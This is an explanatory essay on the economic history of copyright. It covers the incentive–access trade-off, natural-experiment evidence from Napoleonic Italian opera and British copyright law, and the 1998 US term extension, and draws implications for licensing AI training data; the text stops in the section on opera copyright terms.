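# What the economic history of copyright implies for licensing AI training data

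## Copyright, training data and the policy choices

Copyright gives the creator of a book, song, film, photograph or computer program the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt it for a limited time. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, music and code on request, depend on very large collections of such works. Developers train a model by running software that adjusts it until it captures the patterns in the collection. Much of this material is under copyright, so governments have to decide whether developers may use it freely, must ask first, or must pay. Wide access makes AI systems better and cheaper to build. Payment may keep people writing, composing and filming, which would supply new works for readers and for training later models. The policy question is which rule gives wide access to existing works while keeping new ones coming. Economists have measured the effects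 of both access and payment in older markets, chiefly those for books and music.

### What the right covers

Copyright protection is automatic and typically lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, as Peukert (2025) explains in *The economics of copyright and AI*, an analysis for the European Parliament. If a novelist publishes a book at 30 and dies at 80, the book is protected for 120 years. Because registration isn't required, blog posts and holiday photographs have the same protection as bestsellers. Copyright covers only copying, so someone who independently writes the same passage does not infringe it.

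A licence is the owner's permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid, usually for a price and within stated limits. A person who reads a library book needs no licence, because reading makes no copy. But a developer who trains a model downloads the works, stores them in a dataset and processes them, and each of those steps can involve making a copy. That copying needs permission unless an exception covers it, whatever the model later produces.

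Developers cannot easily avoid the problem by using only unprotected works. Peukert cites a community project that assembled 12.4 million captioned public-domain images. The comparable collection scraped from the open web holds about 5 billion, some 400 times as many.

### The trade-off between incentive and access

Writing a novel may take two years, while printing one more copy takes minutes. If anyone may sell copies, competition pushes the price down towards the cost of copying, and the author recovers nothing for the two years. Landes and Posner (1989), in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, built the standard economic account of copyright on this difference between the cost of writing and the cost of copying. An exclusive right lets the author charge more than the copying cost, which pays for the writing but also turns readers away.

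Suppose a thousand people might want a paperback that costs $2 a copy to make, and the most that each would pay ranges evenly from $0 to $20. At a price of $2, 900 people buy it and the author earns nothing. With an exclusive right to sell the book, the author earns the most by charging $11. At that price 450 people buy, and the author makes $9 above cost on each copy, or $4,050 in total. Another 450 people go without, although they value the book at more than the $2 it costs to print, because they value it at less than $11. Their combined loss is $2,025. On a graph of price against number of copies, it is the triangle between the downward-sloping demand line and the flat line for the cost of each copy. Economists call it deadweight loss because no one else gains what these readers lose.

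Whether the loss is worth bearing depends on what the author would have done without the right. If the book cost $3,000 to write and the author will not work at a loss, the book would not exist without it. If the author is a salaried professor who would have written the book anyway, society loses $2,025 for nothing. Even in the first case, $11 is more than the author needs. A price of about $6.40 would cover the $3,000 and shut out roughly 220 readers instead of 450. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Gans, Greenstein and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the US Copyright Office, makes the general point that market power beyond what cost recovery requires is inefficient.

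Copyright's benefits and costs fall on different works, so they should not be balanced book by book, as the legal scholar Lunney points out in *Reflections on the Use and Misuse of Economic Analysis in Copyright* (2026). A stronger right leads to some additional works, but it also raises the price of works that would have appeared anyway. In the example, society gains $3,075, after the cost of writing, from each book that exists only because of copyright, and loses $2,025 on each book that would have existed regardless. Copyright then produces a net benefit only if it adds more than about two new books for every three that would have been written anyway. Lunney adds that the money goes mostly to works that were already profitable. If the top song has a billion streams and a marginal one has fifteen thousand, a change that earns the marginal songwriter one more dollar earns the top songwriter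 about $66,667 more.

Authors, like readers, bear an access cost, meaning the price and trouble of obtaining or reusing an existing work. They borrow plots, characters and chord progressions, and stronger protection makes them pay for these, search for substitutes or disguise the borrowing. Landes and Posner concluded that beyond some level, more copyright protection could reduce the number of new works, because every author also uses earlier works. An AI developer does the same on an enormous scale, and the resulting model is a follow-on work, a new product that builds on earlier ones.

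Doubts about the copyright bargain go back at least to the 1930s, when the English economist Arnold Plant argued that countries would be better off without copyrights and patents, according to a passage by Gary Becker quoted in Techdirt's *Sad* (2012). Breyer (1970), in *The Uneasy Case for Copyright*, could not conclude from the evidence that copyright should be abolished, but argued that extending it was unnecessary and would do harm. Landes and Posner judged that the factors usually cited for doing without copyright, including the copier's late start and the salaries and reputations that authors earn from publishing, reduce the need for protection but do not remove it.

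### The stock of works and the flow of new ones

The incentive argument applies only to works that people have yet to decide to make, since no payment today can change how many novels people wrote in 1995. Seventeen economists made this point in a brief against a twenty-year extension of American copyright that also applied to existing works. Liebowitz and Margolis (2005) summarise it in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*.

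Peukert applies the same reasoning to training data. The stock is all the works already created, and its size is fixed. The flow is the new works creators produce in each period, which may depend on the pay they expect. If an AI company pays a novelist for training on a 1995 novel, the payment adds nothing to the stock, but it can increase the flow if novelists working today see it and conclude that their next book will earn more. Fairness aside, paying for the stock therefore matters economically through its effect on creators' expectations. Peukert allows that creators may live on income from old works while they make new ones, in which case losing income from the stock would also reduce the flow.

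How much the flow of new works responds to creators' expected pay is an empirical question. Economists measure this response as a supply elasticity, the percentage change in new works for a one per cent change in expected pay. With an elasticity of 0.5, a ten per cent rise in expected pay brings five per cent more works. If the elasticity is zero, the rise brings no new works and only moves money from users to creators.

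The stock of existing works is fixed in size, but how much of it developers may use, and how easily, depends on the copyright rule. The stock also goes stale, quickly for news and slowly for literature, so even a developer with free use of everything written so far has an interest in what people write next.

### Four rules for training data

Four rules dominate the debate, and they differ most in what happens when nobody does anything.

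| Rule | Who may use what | Who receives payment | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid exception | Any developer within the exception may use any work it covers | No one | No one beforehand; an owner who thinks the use falls outside the exception must sue |
| Exception with opt-out | Any developer may use any work whose owner has not objected | No one, by default | The owner, by objecting in a recognised way |
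| Negotiated licence (opt-in) | Only a developer with an agreement, and only the works in it | The owner, at the agreed price | The developer, who must find the owner and bargain |
| Compulsory licence | Any developer may use any work in the scheme | Owners, at a fee set by law or a public body | The developer, who must pay, and the body that distributes the money |

Fair use is the American version of an unpaid exception, though it is less certain than it appears in the table. Fisher (1988) describes it as a doctrine under which a court may excuse an apparent infringement when the circumstances make the use "fair". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. A developer may so learn whether it needed a licence only after copying the work, and American courts are still deciding whether AI training requires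 one.

The European Union has written exceptions for text and data mining (the computational analysis of large collections) instead of a fair use doctrine. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) describes the two relevant exceptions, Articles 3 and 4 of the Copyright in the Digital Single Market Directive. Article 3 covers scientific research. Article 4 covers commercial developers too, but lets copyright owners opt out. The EU's AI Act confirms that both articles apply to AI training.

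An owner who opts out can still sell a licence, so an active owner may end up with the same contract under an opt-out rule as under an opt-in rule. The rules differ for owners who do nothing. Photographs on an abandoned blog, for example, are available for training under an opt-out rule but not under an opt-in rule. Peukert notes that in very large populations, participation falls drastically when acting takes even slight effort or expense, so the default largely determines whether most of the web is available.

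Negotiated licences work best when the developer knows whose works it wants. Gans and colleagues give the example of a tool that helps to plot episodes of one television show and learns only from that show's scripts and viewing figures. The parties in that case can bargain without state help. A general-purpose model draws on works from millions of owners, many of them impossible to identify, and the transaction costs (finding owners, bargaining, tracking use and paying out) can exceed what any single work is worth to the developer.

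A compulsory, or statutory, licence avoids bargaining by removing the owner's right to refuse while keeping the right to payment. The National Academies' *Copyright in the Digital Era* (2013) lists mandatory licensing beside limited terms and exceptions as an ordinary means of balancing copyright's benefits and costs. The difficulty is then setting the fee, which a public body has to do without a market price to guide it. If the fee is too low, new works are underfunded, and if it is too high, users of AI pay more than those works require.

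### Measuring what copyright does

Choosing among these rules requires estimates of how creators and users respond, which simple comparisons do not provide. Lunney constructed a deliberately absurd example to show how badly such comparisons can mislead. He compared the copyright industries' share of the American economy with the country's long-run growth rate and found that growth was about 0.17 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of share. As people grow richer, they spend more on entertainment and growth tends to slow, so the two figures are correlated without either causing the other. Treating the correlation as causal would lead to the false conclusion that copyright has made Americans much poorer.

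Economists therefore look for natural experiments, events outside the researchers' control that change the rules for some people or works but not for comparable ones. They usually analyse these with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one province adopts copyright and its neighbour does not. Before the change, the first province publishes 20 novels a year and the second 16; afterwards, they publish 32 and 21. The first has gained 12, but the neighbour gained 5 without a new law, perhaps because literacy was rising in both. Subtracting 5 from 12 gives an estimated effect of copyright of 7 novels a year. This estimate assumes that, without the law, both provinces would have gained the same number of novels. If the first also opened a university that year, the university may account for some of the 7.

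Real cases are seldom so tidy, but accidents of law can come close. *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship* (MacGarvie and Moser, 2015) describes a British act of 1814 that was meant to clarify publishers' duty to deposit new books with libraries. The act also lengthened copyright, but by different amounts for different books. Books by authors who had died soon after publication went from 14 years of protection to 28. Living authors already had 28 years if they survived the first 14, and they now kept their rights for life if they outlived the 28. Researchers can compare the two groups of books before and after the act. Because the act arose from a dispute over deposit, there is little reason to think that Parliament was responding to the market for dead authors' books.

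Modern copyright laws rarely allow a clean test of their effects. Lunney, who favours weaker copyright, describes an unbroken expansion in their scope, length and penalties. Industry groups campaign for this expansion. Since 1990 the International Intellectual Property Alliance, an American trade coalition, has issued more than twenty reports on the economic importance of the copyright industries, and politicians have used such figures to argue for stricter law. Laws that an industry has sought tend to arrive when its fortunes are already changing, which makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. They also usually apply to the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group. Since legislatures hardly ever shorten copyright, there is almost no direct evidence of what a cut would do. Techdirt's *Study Shows That Wartime Program To Abolish Copyright On German Science Books* (2018) makes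 this complaint and points to an indirect test, a 1942 American programme for republishing German science books.

Most of the usable evidence comes from shocks that copyright lobbies did not cause. The video recorder and file sharing suddenly made unauthorised copying easier. War changed the law in parts of Italy, where French rule introduced copyright in 1801 while neighbouring states had none.

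## Places that gained copyright for the first time

Before 1801, Italian opera composers earned a single fee for each score, which the theatre manager who commissioned it paid on delivery. After the premiere, any other theatre could stage the opera without paying the composer if it could get hold of the music. Theatre managers bribed copyists for it, or hired a minor composer to rebuild the orchestral parts from the printed vocal score. Composers coped by reusing music from one town's opera in another's. Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyright and Creativity*, measured what happened when Napoleon's victories gave only some of these composers a right to further payment. They argue that earlier research had not isolated the effect of copyright on the creation of new works.

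### How the war divided Italy

Napoleon invaded Italy in 1796 and a year later created the Cisalpine Republic in the north. In May 1801 the republic adopted a word-for-word translation of France's copyright law of 1793. Composers gained exclusive rights for life, their heirs kept those rights for ten more years, and theatre companies could no longer perform a work without consent. The law applied in Lombardy and Venetia, the regions around Milan and Venice.

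Most other Italian states came under French rule later, when France was exporting a different law, its civil code of 1804. The code abolished feudal privileges, but it left existing copyright in place and did not introduce it elsewhere. Sardinia, Parma, Tuscany, Naples and the Papal State therefore came under French influence between 1804 and 1812 without gaining copyright. The Papal State adopted it in 1826, the Two Sicilies (the kingdom that included Naples) in 1828, and the rest in 1840. In the north, battles and treaties determined when copyright arrived, and composers had no influence on the timing.

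Giorcelli and Moser collected data on 2,598 operas that premiered in eight states between 1770 and 1900, all by Italian-born composers, 705 in total. Their main comparison uses the 677 operas that opened between 1781 and 1820. Opera suits this kind of study because premieres were public and left unusually complete records. Composers usually finished an opera in four to eight weeks, so a new law could affect output within the year. Rossini, for example, received the commission for *The Barber of Seville* in mid-December 1815, and the opera opened in Rome the following February.

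### More operas, and more that lasted

In Lombardy and Venetia, output rose from 1.6 new operas per state per year in the two decades before the law to 4.6 in the two decades after. In the six other states, it rose from 1.4 to 2.1. A difference-in-differences estimate attributes about 2.2 additional operas per state per year to copyright, or 157 per cent of the earlier average of 1.4. Output in the two groups had followed similar trends during the 1790s. A gap opened in 1801 and persisted in every year but one until 1820. A statistical model designed for small counts gives a smaller effect, somewhat less than a doubling.

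Giorcelli and Moser judged the quality of the extra operas by their popularity and survival, rather than by artistic merit. They checked which operas appear in Alfred Loewenberg's *Annals of Opera*, a reference work on notable performances. They also checked which ones the Metropolitan Opera in New York staged between 1900 and 2014, and which were on sale at Amazon as complete recordings in 2014.

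| New operas per state per year | Lombardy and Venetia, 1781–1800 | Lombardy and Venetia, 1801–1820 | Other states, 1781–1800 | Other states, 1801–1820 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.58 | 4.55 | 1.35 | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| In the *Annals* | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Staged at the Metropolitan | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| On Amazon | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

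The number of lasting operas grew faster than the number of operas overall, but the counts are small. Lombardy and Venetia produced four of the Metropolitan's operas in the first twenty years and 25 in the second, and one or two stars can change such counts a lot. Giorcelli and Moser therefore also compared each composer's output with and without copyright. A composer wrote about 1.5 more operas a year in a state with copyright, roughly double the earlier rate. The finding on quality depends heavily on the most prolific composers. Dropping the top tenth changes little. Dropping the top fifth leaves a similar estimate for the number of operas, but the margins of error become so wide that neither the gain in number nor the gain in lasting works is clearly different from zero.

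### What a repeat performance was worth

The law let composers charge for repeat performances, and a few surviving documents give the rates. In January 1802 Giuseppe Mosca agreed to write an opera for La Scala in Milan for 3,500 francs, plus 250 francs for each repeat that season. Stefano Pavesi had received 200 francs per repeat in Venice since 1801. In 1803 he told the royal theatre in Turin, where there was no copyright, that its offer of 3,000 francs was less than he could earn in Venice. Giovanni Pacini accepted 6,000 francs from La Scala for the carnival season of 1820, plus 300 francs per repeat.

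The amount this added depended on the length of the run. Before 1801, the study's records show an average of about six repeats in the year of the premiere. Six repeats would have brought Mosca another 1,500 francs, or 43 per cent on top of his fee, and Pacini another 1,800, or 30 per cent. Mosca needed fourteen repeats to double his fee, and Pacini twenty. These figures are upper limits on the composers' gains from the law for a given length of run, since theatres may have cut the delivery fee to offset the new payments.

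In these contracts the extra money came from the theatre that had commissioned the opera. It is less clear whether composers could also collect from other theatres in the early years. Giorcelli and Moser found no case between 1801 and 1820 of a second theatre in Lombardy or Venetia reviving an opera that the law protected, and they conclude that enforcement worked. But they also found no revivals there of operas from the other states, which anyone could perform freely. Enforcement cannot explain the lack of revivals of these unprotected operas, so gaps in the performance records may account for both findings.

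By mid-century publishers were earning money from the right more widely. In 1850 Giovanni Ricordi, Verdi's publisher, proposed charging small theatres 250 or 300 lire each, because many such fees would bring in more than ten or twelve fees of 1,000 lire. His field agents enforced the scheme. *What Is Copyright Good For?* concludes from the history of music publishing that rights earn little without a business model to exploit them.

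If composers' pay rose by 30 to 43 per cent and the number of operas by 157 per cent, the supply elasticity would be roughly 3.5 to 5, which is too high to be a believable response to pay alone. Impresarios gained too, which is part of the explanation. Rivals could no longer stage a hit for free after another theatre had paid for it, so commissioning operas became a better investment. Another possible explanation is that something besides copyright was increasing opera production in the north.

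### How much of it was Milan?

Leaving Milan out of the data cuts the estimated effect from 2.2 operas a year to 1.0. Leaving out Venice as well cuts it to 0.9, which is 66 per cent of the earlier average. So copyright was followed by more operas in the smaller cities too, but more than half of the estimated effect comes from Milan, which had just become a capital. Giorcelli and Moser quote a historian who describes intellectuals and artists flowing into Milan under Napoleon.

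They tested several rival explanations. Controlling for how long each state had been under French influence leaves the estimate at about 2.2. They also read all 414 laws, edicts and public announcements that the republic issued between 1797 and 1805 and found none besides the copyright law that concerned artistic work. France and Austria made peace in February 1801, three months before the copyright law, but a recovery from the war seems an unlikely explanation because output in Lombardy and Venetia had not fallen behind the other states during the fighting. None of these checks rules out the advantage of being the capital as an explanation.

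The effect was larger in cities with more theatres. Copyright was associated with 0.27 more operas a year in cities with one theatre, where the earlier average was 0.22, and with 1.9 more in cities with two or more, where the earlier average was 1.0. This fits the proposed mechanism, because a right to charge for each performance is worth more where there are more performances. But Milan and Venice were the only cities in the copyright states that the study lists as having more than one theatre, so an opera boom in Milan for any other reason would produce much the same pattern.

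Evidence from other kinds of work is similarly mixed. The number of new symphonies rose by 3.4 per state per year from a base of only 0.8, proportionally more than operas did. Giorcelli and Moser take this as confirmation, but a general musical boom in the north would also explain it. Librettos, the texts set to music, are stronger evidence. The 1801 law gave them a separate copyright, and librettists earned money from selling printed copies. Before the law, only about one new opera in six used a new libretto. Afterwards, that share rose by 53 percentage points more in Lombardy and Venetia than elsewhere. A boom alone would less easily explain so large a shift, whereas copyright gave theatres a reason to order new texts once old ones had owners.

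Because only two states had copyright, their gains could also be due to chance. In the study's averages for 1770–1800 and 1801–1825, output rose from 0.7 to 5.0 operas a year in Lombardy, by far the largest increase, and from 1.4 to 3.4 in Venetia. But it also rose from 1.0 to 3.4 in the Papal State and from 2.1 to 4.6 in the Two Sicilies, neither of which had copyright. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight states, Lombardy and Venetia had the third-largest combined gain, behind Lombardy paired with the Two Sicilies and Lombardy paired with the Papal State. A pair drawn at random would rank in the top three about one time in nine, and economists usually want a probability of one in twenty or less before they rule out chance.

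Giorcelli and Moser's own calculations are more favourable. The standard error grows by two thirds when they compute it from state averages instead of treating every year as separate evidence, but the estimate is still more than three times its standard error. They also compared Lombardy with a "synthetic" Lombardy, a weighted blend of states that resembled it in theatre seats and active composers. The synthetic Lombardy produced about half as many operas as the real one.

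It is also unclear exactly where the law applied. Venice officially belonged to Austria until the end of 1805, but a contemporary list of places under the republic's laws includes it, and Pavesi's letter suggests that composers there received the new payments. Dropping Venetia raises the estimate to 3.3. The same list includes Modena and Bologna, which the study counts as places without copyright. If the law applied there too, the comparison understates the law's effect.

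Later adoptions offer another test. Giorcelli and Moser estimate that, across all of Italy from 1770 to 1900, states produced 2.6 more operas a year when they had copyright, but they consider these estimates less reliable than the 1801 comparison. Simple averages give weaker evidence that copyright increased output. The four states that first adopted copyright in 1840 premiered 5.8 operas a year between them in the twelve years before and 5.9 in the twenty-five years after. The Two Sicilies premiered 14 a year without copyright in 1826 and 1827, and 17 a year once it had copyright.

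The direction of the 1801 result is easier to trust than its size. Output rose in the same year as the law, both inside and outside the big cities, and librettos changed as one would expect from a new right in texts. But the 157 per cent figure is not a sound basis for forecasting what creators would do today.

### New operas or relocated ones

Giorcelli and Moser traced composers' careers and found that none who had worked in the other six Italian states moved to Lombardy or Venetia after 1801. Copyright therefore did not raise output in Lombardy and Venetia by drawing composers from the rest of Italy, where the loss would have offset the gain.

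The study counts 26 returns by Italian composers from France and Austria to Lombardy and Venetia between 1781 and 1800, and 78 between 1801 and 1820. These returns mattered because the two states premiered only about 180 operas in the later period. The returning composers were better than average, and they added more to the number of lasting operas than to the total. When Giorcelli and Moser separate them out, the other composers still wrote about 1.1 more operas a year each, a rise of 92 per cent. Composers who only ever worked in the state of their first premiere show no gain, although there were few of them and the estimate is imprecise. Giorcelli and Moser suggest that competition from the returning composers held them back.

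Some of the returning composers would presumably have written operas in Paris or Vienna instead. To that extent, Milan's gain was a loss to other cities, and the world's output of new works grew by less than Lombardy's did. A government that counts only the works made at home will therefore overestimate the effect of its copyright law.

### British novelists after 1814

The opera contracts are too few to show how far copyright raises creators' pay in general. MacGarvie and Moser have far more records, taken from the ledgers and letters of eleven British publishers. The data cover 207 works, almost all novels, by 105 authors between 1800 and 1829. These authors already had copyright, and the Act of 1814 lengthened it.

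After adjusting for inflation, the median payment for a title doubled, from £84 in the period up to 1814 to £166 afterwards. The average tripled, from £164 to £494. For comparison, a working man earned about £24 in 1800. Much of the rise in the average was due to Walter Scott, whose first novel came out in 1814 and who earned about £2,570 for each of the fifteen that followed. Without Scott, the median still rose by 59 per cent, to £132, and the average by 60 per cent, to £248.

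Nearly all of the increase came from contracts in which the publisher bought the copyright for a lump sum and took the whole risk. The median lump sum rose from £112 before the Act to £362 after it. Other contracts split the profits between publisher and author, usually in half, and the median author on these earned £48 before the Act and £46 after it. MacGarvie and Moser suggest that publishers offered profit shares on riskier books, which were unlikely to sell for long enough to benefit from longer copyright.

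Strumpf (2015), in *Comment on "Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship"*, finds the figures convincing but the size of the increase puzzling. Very few novels still sold in quantity 28 years after publication, so the right to sales that late should not have been worth much. According to life tables, the average author in the data, who was 43, could expect to live about another 29 years, so extending a 28-year copyright to the end of the author's life added roughly one year. The longer protection for authors who died early was useful to a publisher buying the rights, but hardly enough to triple the price. MacGarvie and Moser point out that payments rose most for authors under thirty, who stood to gain more extra years, but that comparison is based on five titles before the Act and five after.

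There is no unaffected group of authors for comparison, and MacGarvie and Moser describe their findings as descriptive rather than causal. Growing demand for novels alone could have raised payments. They also cite an earlier set of 93 payments to writers of the Scottish Enlightenment between 1746 and 1800, which rose independently of a change in authors' rights in 1774. Even if the Act raised payments, as it raised book prices, Strumpf notes that the data do not show whether authors wrote more. The British evidence is about pay, so the Italian evidence is the better guide to whether copyright leads to new works.

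### Composers and publishers without copyright

Some places went a long time with little or no copyright and still produced great music and literature. *The Emergence of Musical Copyright in Europe from 1709 to 1850* (Scherer, 2008) shows that a golden age of composition took place in countries that gave musical works no protection. Strumpf points out that some of the most notable Romantic authors were German, and the German states had almost no copyright law in the early nineteenth century. These cases prove that great work can appear without copyright, but we can't tell from them how much more or less of it there would have been with copyright.

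Scherer also tested whether copyright drew more people into composing, and called the result inconclusive. Giorcelli and Moser describe an earlier version of his comparison, from 2004, as finding no effect on the number of composers in each country. This is compatible with the opera study, because countries differ in many things besides copyright, and a comparison between them can easily miss a moderate effect. Counting composers also misses any change in how much each one writes, which is where the opera study found its effect.

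Better pay can reduce a creator's output. Verdi wrote fourteen operas in the 1840s, seven in the 1850s and two in the 1860s, then one in each of the next three decades. Scherer argues that copyright income let Verdi work less. Economists call this a backward-bending supply curve. Beyond some level of income, people take part of any further gain as free time. Verdi's late operas include *Aida* and *Otello*, so the quality of his work did not fall with his output. Scherer adds that Verdi's fortune may have drawn other talented people into composing. The supply elasticity for a whole profession combines both responses, so a study of established stars alone could get its sign wrong.

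The United States did not grant copyright to foreigners until 1891, and Strumpf notes that reprinting British books became a large part of the American book business. Between 1832 and 1858, the publisher Ticknor and Fields charged higher prices for its pirated books by European authors than for its copyrighted books by Americans, according to Zorina Khan's *The Democratization of Invention* (2005), as MacGarvie and Moser report. American publishers could choose which European titles to reprint and had every reason to pick proven successes, so the comparison is probably between popular European books and ordinary American ones, and piracy did not itself raise the prices. Still, the prices suggest that American authors at this firm were not competing with cheaper foreign books. They do not show how many books Americans wrote, or what British authors would have written with American income.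 Denying copyright to foreigners gives the importing country wider access to existing foreign works, while any loss of new works is mainly of those by writers abroad.

### Who responds to a first right

The opera composers who seem to have responded to copyright earned their living by composing. Of the 493 composers whose fathers' occupations Giorcelli and Moser could trace, 43 per cent were the sons of musicians, and many came from poor families. They wrote on commission, within weeks, for theatres whose performances were public and easy to count. Gaining copyright for the first time is likely to do less for people who earn their living in other ways. MacGarvie and Moser cite a survey of 5,000 American musicians, including performers and teachers, in which the average respondent got only 12 per cent of their revenue from sources related to copyright. Composers in the top income bracket got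 68 per cent.

Mosca had no copyright before 1801, and the new right was worth perhaps 43 per cent of his fee. Today's composers and novelists, by contrast, can already charge for copies and performances, and they keep that right whether or not developers have to pay for training. A training fee would add to their existing income, and if it were small by comparison, the opera study gives no reason to expect a large increase in new works. The Italian case becomes more relevant if AI products take away the sales and commissions that existing rights now bring in. Professionals who write to order would then be closer to the position of a composer in 1800, and they are the group whose output appears to have depended most on having a right at all.

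## Laws that made copyright last longer

Milan's composers went from having no copyright to having one that lasted for life plus ten years. Modern legislatures mostly extend copyrights that already outlast the author. In 1998 the US Congress extended copyright from fifty to seventy years after the author's death, for old works as well as new ones. The extra royalties come so late that their value to a writer depends mainly on the interest rate.

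### What a royalty in eighty years is worth

At an interest rate of 7 per cent, $1 grows to $1.07 in a year, so a dollar due next year is worth about 93 cents today. Each further year of waiting divides that value by 1.07 again. A dollar due in 80 years is worth less than half a cent today.

Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues (2002), in *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998*, applied this reasoning to the new law. They were the seventeen economists, five of them Nobel laureates, who wrote in support of Eric Eldred. Eldred published old books online and was challenging the law before the Supreme Court in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*. In their example, an author publishes a book 30 years before dying, and it earns the same amount every year. The old law gave the author and heirs 80 years of royalties, and the new one gives them 100. For a royalty of $1 a year, the calculation at 7 per cent runs as follows:

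1. The first 80 payments are worth (1 − 1/1.07⁸⁰) ÷ 0.07, or $14.22, on the day of publication.
2. Twenty payments starting next year would be worth (1 − 1/1.07²⁰) ÷ 0.07, or $10.59.
3. The twenty extra payments start 80 years later than that, so their value is $10.59 ÷ 1.07⁸⁰. Since 1.07⁸⁰ is about 224, they are worth 4.7 cents.
4. The extension therefore adds 0.047 ÷ 14.22, or 0.33 per cent.

If the first 80 years of royalties on a novel are worth $50,000 at publication, the extension adds $166. The result is sensitive to the interest rate after inflation. Akerlof and colleagues reported results for rates of 5, 7 and 10 per cent, and the figures for 3 per cent come from the same formula.

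| Interest rate | Gain from the extension | Value of years 81–100 | Value of years 1–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.6% | 140 cents | $30.20 |
| 5% | 1.28% | 25 cents | $19.60 |
| 7% | 0.33% | 4.7 cents | $14.22 |
| 10% | 0.04% | 0.4 cents | $10.00 |

Akerlof and colleagues thought an interest rate of 7 per cent was realistic, perhaps even low, because investors demand a higher return on income as uncertain as royalties. They also assumed that royalties stay constant, which exaggerates the gain because most works lose value with age. Before 1976, fewer than 15 per cent of American copyright owners paid the few dollars it cost to renew. If royalties fell by 5 per cent a year, the gain at 7 per cent interest would be less than 0.01 per cent. By 1998 copyright already lasted so long that making it perpetual would have added at most another 0.12 per cent.

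For books that already existed, the extension began costing readers money at once, because they went on paying more for works that were about to go out of copyright. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a loss to readers today counts 224 times as much as the same loss in 80 years.

Akerlof and colleagues doubted that owners of old copyrights would spend the windfall on new works. A publisher with access to investors already funds every book that it expects to earn more than the cost of capital, so extra cash would not lead it to fund more. They made an exception for a poor artist who cannot borrow, but such an artist was unlikely to own a copyright that was about to expire. The Supreme Court still upheld the law.

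Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*, replied that a small rise in pay can still bring many new works if many would-be authors are just short of the income at which they would start writing. Readers would enjoy the additional books straight away, while the harm from the longer term on new books would come eighty years later. The correction is fair, because the brief had stressed how little authors would gain and said almost nothing about how they would respond. In the earlier example of the $11 paperback, a book that only just covers its costs gives its readers $2,025 of consumer surplus, and copyright costs other readers the same amount in lost purchases. With those numbers, the benefit of a longer term for new books exceeds the harm if the supply elasticity is above one.

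Neither side had an estimate of that elasticity, but the number of extra books would be small in any case. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 0.33 per cent rise in pay would bring one more book for every 600. Even with an elasticity of 5, the top of the implausibly high range that the opera figures implied, it would bring only one more for every 60.

Liebowitz and Margolis also objected that successful books last longer than average survival rates suggest. In a sample of 236 titles from the 1920s, 54 per cent of the bestsellers were still in print after 58 years, compared with 33 per cent of the rest. But the 0.33 per cent figure already assumes that a book's sales never fall, so it would be no higher for bestsellers that stay in print longer.

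### Doubling a short term

Extra years of copyright are worth much more when they come sooner. The British act of 1814 raised the term from 14 to 28 years for books whose authors had died within 14 years of publication. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, and assuming constant royalties, the added years raise the value of the copyright by 39 per cent. That is more than a hundred times the proportional gain from the American law of 1998, although actual royalties would have declined over time.

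*Dead poets' property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2018) estimates that the price of books by dead authors rose by roughly 50 per cent after the act. It compares them with books by living authors, whose protection the act barely lengthened, because growing literacy or cheaper paper should have affected the prices of both groups alike.

*Dead Poet's Property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2015), the working paper that preceded the article, uses prices for 1,072 editions from 1790 to 1840 and bases its main comparison on the 902 that appeared within 14 years of a book's first publication. The average price of a dead author's book rose from 17.7 shillings before the act to 37.6 afterwards, about four weeks' pay for a working man, while the average for a living author's book fell from 17.6 to 16.9.

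The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The increase was 147 per cent in the working paper, about three times the published figure, and only 45 of the 902 editions were by dead authors. Some of those 45 editions were expensive memorials, such as an 85-shilling *Works and Life* of Lord Byron. The increase remained when Li and colleagues left out Byron and Walter Scott and, separately, when they left out authors who had died within the past year, whose books tend to sell at a premium.

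They also ran a placebo test, which checks for an effect where there should be none. Books whose authors had died between 14 and 28 years after publication already had 28 years of protection and gained nothing from the act. A rise in the price of these books would have suggested that dead authors had simply come into fashion. The estimated rise was 3.3 shillings, compared with 26.3 in the working paper's main comparison, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the test used only 68 editions, and its margin of error was wide enough to include a rise as large as the main one, so it only weakly supports the main result.

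Li and colleagues use price discrimination over time to explain why a longer term would raise the price of a book today. The publisher sells first to the readers who will pay most and lowers the price later. Suppose that printing costs nothing and that the most each reader would pay is spread evenly from nothing to 12 shillings. A publisher with time for only one edition before rivals enter earns most by charging 6 shillings, which half the readers will pay. With time for two editions, it can charge 8 shillings first and 4 later, selling to a third of the readers each time. The opening price and the publisher's income both rise by a third.

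Thomas Moore's poem *Lalla Rookh* followed this pattern. It cost 42 shillings in 1817, 14 in the 1820s, 5 after 1829 and 2.5 by 1855. When its copyright ended in 1859, two rival publishers brought out editions at 1.5 shillings. Some readers knew that prices would fall, and waited. The philanthropist Hannah More told her bookseller to send Scott's *Rokeby* as soon as it cost 12 shillings. Such waiting limits how much a publisher can charge at first, but in the model it does not remove the price increase.

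Higher prices probably led to fewer copies being printed. Print runs for dead authors' books fell by an estimated 55 per cent relative to those for living authors, although chance could explain a fall of that size. Excluding Scott, whose novels had enormous print runs, the estimated fall was 68 per cent, and the statistical evidence for it was stronger. Both estimates are based on only 16 editions by dead authors.

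Owen Rees, of the publisher Longman, told a parliamentary committee in 1818 that he would give up the additional 14 years of copyright to avoid supplying eleven free copies of each book to libraries. He was lobbying against the library copies, so he had a reason to understate the value of the extra years, which publishers had received in exchange. Li and colleagues conclude that lengthening a short copyright may benefit society by raising authors' pay. The higher payments to British novelists after 1814 fit that view, but there is no count of new books to confirm it.

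### Longer terms for opera

Giorcelli and Moser counted new operas in Lombardy and Venetia, two Italian states that adopted copyright in 1801 and extended it from life plus 10 years to life plus 30 in 1840, and to life plus 40 in 1865. The states premiered an average of 5.59 new operas per state per year under the first term, 5.60 under the second and 5.1 under the third.

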